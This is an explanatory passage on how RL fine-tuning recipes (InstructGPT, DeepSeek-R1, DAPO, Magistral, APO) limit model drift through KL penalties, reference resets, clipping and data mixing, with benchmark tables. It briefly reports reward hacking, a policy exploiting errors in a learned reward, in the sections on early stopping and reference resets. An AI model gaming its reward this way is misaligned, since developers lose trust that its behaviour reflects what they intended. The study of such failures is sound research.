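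OpenAI also had people rate the outputs of models trained with different KL coefficients (β). Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. So some penalty helped, at least with a learned reward.

But the penalty did not protect the model's other abilities. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO with the KL penalty | PPO with the KL penalty and pretraining loss |
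|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

OpenAI's remedy, shown in the last column, was to keep training on ordinary pretraining text during RL. It used eight pretraining examples for every sampled completion and multiplied their gradient by 27.8. This doubled the training time.

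OpenAI tested whether a stronger KL penalty could also remove the performance losses on DROP and SQuADv2. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, and used the pretrained model as the anchor. The performance losses remained, and the reward fell considerably. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more did remove them. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in RL, which came from OpenAI's customers and were mostly requests for text, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range.

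*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a later study of learning from preferences, suggests that the best KL coefficient β depends on the reward model. It used a fixed β of 0.05 but lowered it to 0.0325 for reward models with 70 billion parameters. Smaller reward models did not benefit from the lower value. This makes sense if the penalty partly serves to limit the damage from errors in the reward, and it suggests that training on an automatic checker could use an even weaker penalty.

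### DeepSeek-R1: a small penalty and a moving reference

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, using automatic checks of the answer and its format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training run used GRPO with 16 answers per question, β = 0.001 and the k3 estimator in the loss. Training lasted 10,400 steps, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

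A penalty of this size is very weak. When the policy is more likely than the reference to write a text, k3 at β = 0.001 has a weight of less than 0.001, while the standardised rewards are usually around 1. The penalty's weight reaches 1 only when the policy samples a text that it is about a thousand times less likely to write than the reference is. The penalty matters more when all 16 answers earn the same reward, because it is then the only term in the gradient.

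The resets weaken the link with the base model further, because after the first one, at step 400, the loss no longer includes the base model. If each of the 26 stages reached its exact optimum, the final policy would match that of a single stage with β = 0.00004. This smaller β would hardly change the target, which at β = 0.001 is already almost exactly the base model conditioned on success. A reset therefore mainly affects the path of training, by removing any pull back towards an older policy. DeepSeek similarly explains that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that renewing the reference balances exploration against stability.

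DeepSeek also says it put the penalty in the loss because PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. A long answer therefore accumulates a larger penalty, which may keep the model from learning to reason at length. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens loses 0.1 units of reward and one of 1,000 tokens loses 0.01.

Tang and Munos, by contrast, consider it an error to omit this accumulated penalty from the gradient. A developer who wants long answers may reasonably prefer the incomplete gradient. The run then no longer maximises reward minus the KL penalty, so the formula for π* poorly describes what the run optimises.

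R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek evidently preferred to reward the property it wanted rather than raise β, which would have restricted every kind of change.

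R1 also combines RL with supervised training, which this comparison has treated as alternatives. After the first RL stage, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from the model, kept only the correct ones, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This gave about 600,000 examples for supervised training, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. Rejection fine-tuning thus consolidated what the model had learned from RL and filtered for qualities that the first reward had not captured. DeepSeek then ran a second RL stage.

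Some small-scale evidence suggests that resetting the reference has effects beyond lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference but used β/2 in the second stage, β/3 in the third, and so on. Both methods have the same exact optimum at every stage. The schedule beat a fixed β but did not match the resets. The paper's explanation is that a new reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. Longer stages also gave a better trade-off between KL and true reward in a one-billion-parameter model trained to summarise. The paper's explanation fits learned rewards better than it fits R1-Zero's automatic checks.

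### Runs without a penalty

DAPO, the GRPO variant from the earlier comparisons, has no KL term. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed it to train Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the penalty is useful for adjusting a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but unnecessary for teaching it to reason at length, because a model can move far from that point as it learns to do so.

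Mistral gives a similar reason for removing the KL penalty in *Magistral* (2025), its report on a family of reasoning models. Under GRPO, the policy moved far from the reference even with the penalty, and Mistral judged that keeping a second copy of the model wasn't worth the compute. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

A policy's large move away from its base model doesn't show that all of the movement is useful, since some of it may improve reasoning while the rest damages other abilities. If the policy moves far despite a penalty, the coefficient may be too small. The compute argument against the penalty is more convincing, because even a penalty that barely affects the gradient requires the reference model to process every sampled answer.

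*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a better argument for dropping the KL penalty. In training on human feedback, the reward model learns from text that the reference model wrote, so its scores may be unreliable on other text. A program that compares answers or counts tokens doesn't depend on the reference model in this way. This removes one reason for the penalty, but not the need to preserve variety or abilities outside the trained task.

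The main recipes compare as follows:

| Model or method | Anchor of the penalty | β | Estimator | Resets | Reported drift or side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Supervised starting model | 0.02 | Log-ratio in the reward | None | Losses in reading comprehension and translation, largely reversed by pretraining data |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Recent policy | 0.001 | k3 in the loss | Every 400 steps | Mixed languages, poor readability |
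| DeepSeek-R1, first RL stage | Recent policy | 0.001 | k3 in the loss | Every 400 steps | Language mixing, countered by a separate reward |
| DAPO | No penalty | – | – | – | Loss of variety, and gibberish in long answers, before changes to clipping and token weights |
| Magistral | No penalty | – | – | – | Large divergence under GRPO, even with a penalty |

### What limits drift instead

Clipping is the most obvious substitute for a KL penalty. DAPO keeps the usual lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops its update, while one with a probability of 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. The developers found that this asymmetry made answers less varied and that the higher limit helped to maintain variety. *Scaling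 Up RL* (2025) adopts the same change for prolonged training. Mistral also raised the upper limit, but found that the value needed careful tuning to keep training stable.

Clipping slows drift but doesn't limit its total size, because the ratio resets to 1 with each new round of sampling. If a token's probability rises by 28% in every round, it goes from 0.01 to 0.9 in 19 rounds. Clipping was much looser in R1's first RL stage, where DeepSeek set the clipping range to 10, which lets a ratio reach 11 and puts no effective limit on decreases. DeepSeek reports that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values could make training unstable.

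Fresh samples protect in a different way, because a fault that becomes common soon appears in the training data. DeepSeek and the DAPO team both sampled 8,192 answers at a time and took 16 gradient steps before sampling again. This only helps if the loss penalises the fault strongly enough. GRPO's usual loss averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000. The DAPO team found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, and that this loss penalised them too weakly. Giving every token equal weight kept answer length and entropy from rising excessively.

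All these recipes use small learning rates, such as 0.000003 for R1 and 0.000001 for DAPO. The range of workable rates can be narrow. In OpenAI's experiments without pretraining data, every InstructGPT run with 1.3 or 6 billion parameters diverged when the learning rate exceeded about 0.000008. A lower rate reduces the change at each step, but the total change can still be large over a run as long as R1-Zero's, which took more than 10,000 steps.

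Developers can also stop early. In R1's second RL stage, DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. OpenAI found that doubling the length of a 1.3-billion-parameter run lowered scores on DROP and SQuADv2 from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it, even with pretraining data mixed in.

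Mixing in other data is the most direct way to address lost abilities, and developers' experience with it matches the controlled experiments. Riemer and colleagues found that replaying web text removed most of the forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had much the same effect in RL. DeepSeek's 200,000 general examples may have helped in the same way, although they also taught R1 new skills.

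### How much the recipes prove

A successful run shows that its combination of choices can work, but not that each choice was necessary. *DAPO*, for example, adds five techniques to a GRPO baseline one after another and reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 50%. Removing the KL penalty is not one of the five, so these results don't show whether it helped. The later recipes aren't fully independent evidence either, because *Magistral* and *UloRL* both cite *DAPO* as a model for their changes.

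*APO* (2025) tested removing the KL penalty in models that process both images and text. Models trained without it learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks, but did consistently worse on general benchmarks. The paper also reports that their reasoning gradually deteriorated, which it attributes to forgetting. Its solution is to weaken the penalty for correct answers to difficult questions, where a large change is most likely to be useful, and to keep it stronger elsewhere.

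This result differs from those of the small text-only runs in the previous section, where removing the penalty mostly made little difference to forgetting. The models, data and length of training all differ, so both results could be right. But *APO* shows why a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that the penalty was unnecessary. A developer who tests only the trained task will see the benefit of removing the penalty but miss most of the forgetting.

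Published recipes are also incomplete. The DAPO team's first attempt with GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47% from the same base model, and the team suspects that DeepSeek's report left out important details. The team makes the same complaint about OpenAI's account of its o1 reasoning model. Leading closed developers don't publish their KL coefficients, so the open recipes don't show whether those developers' largest runs still use a penalty.
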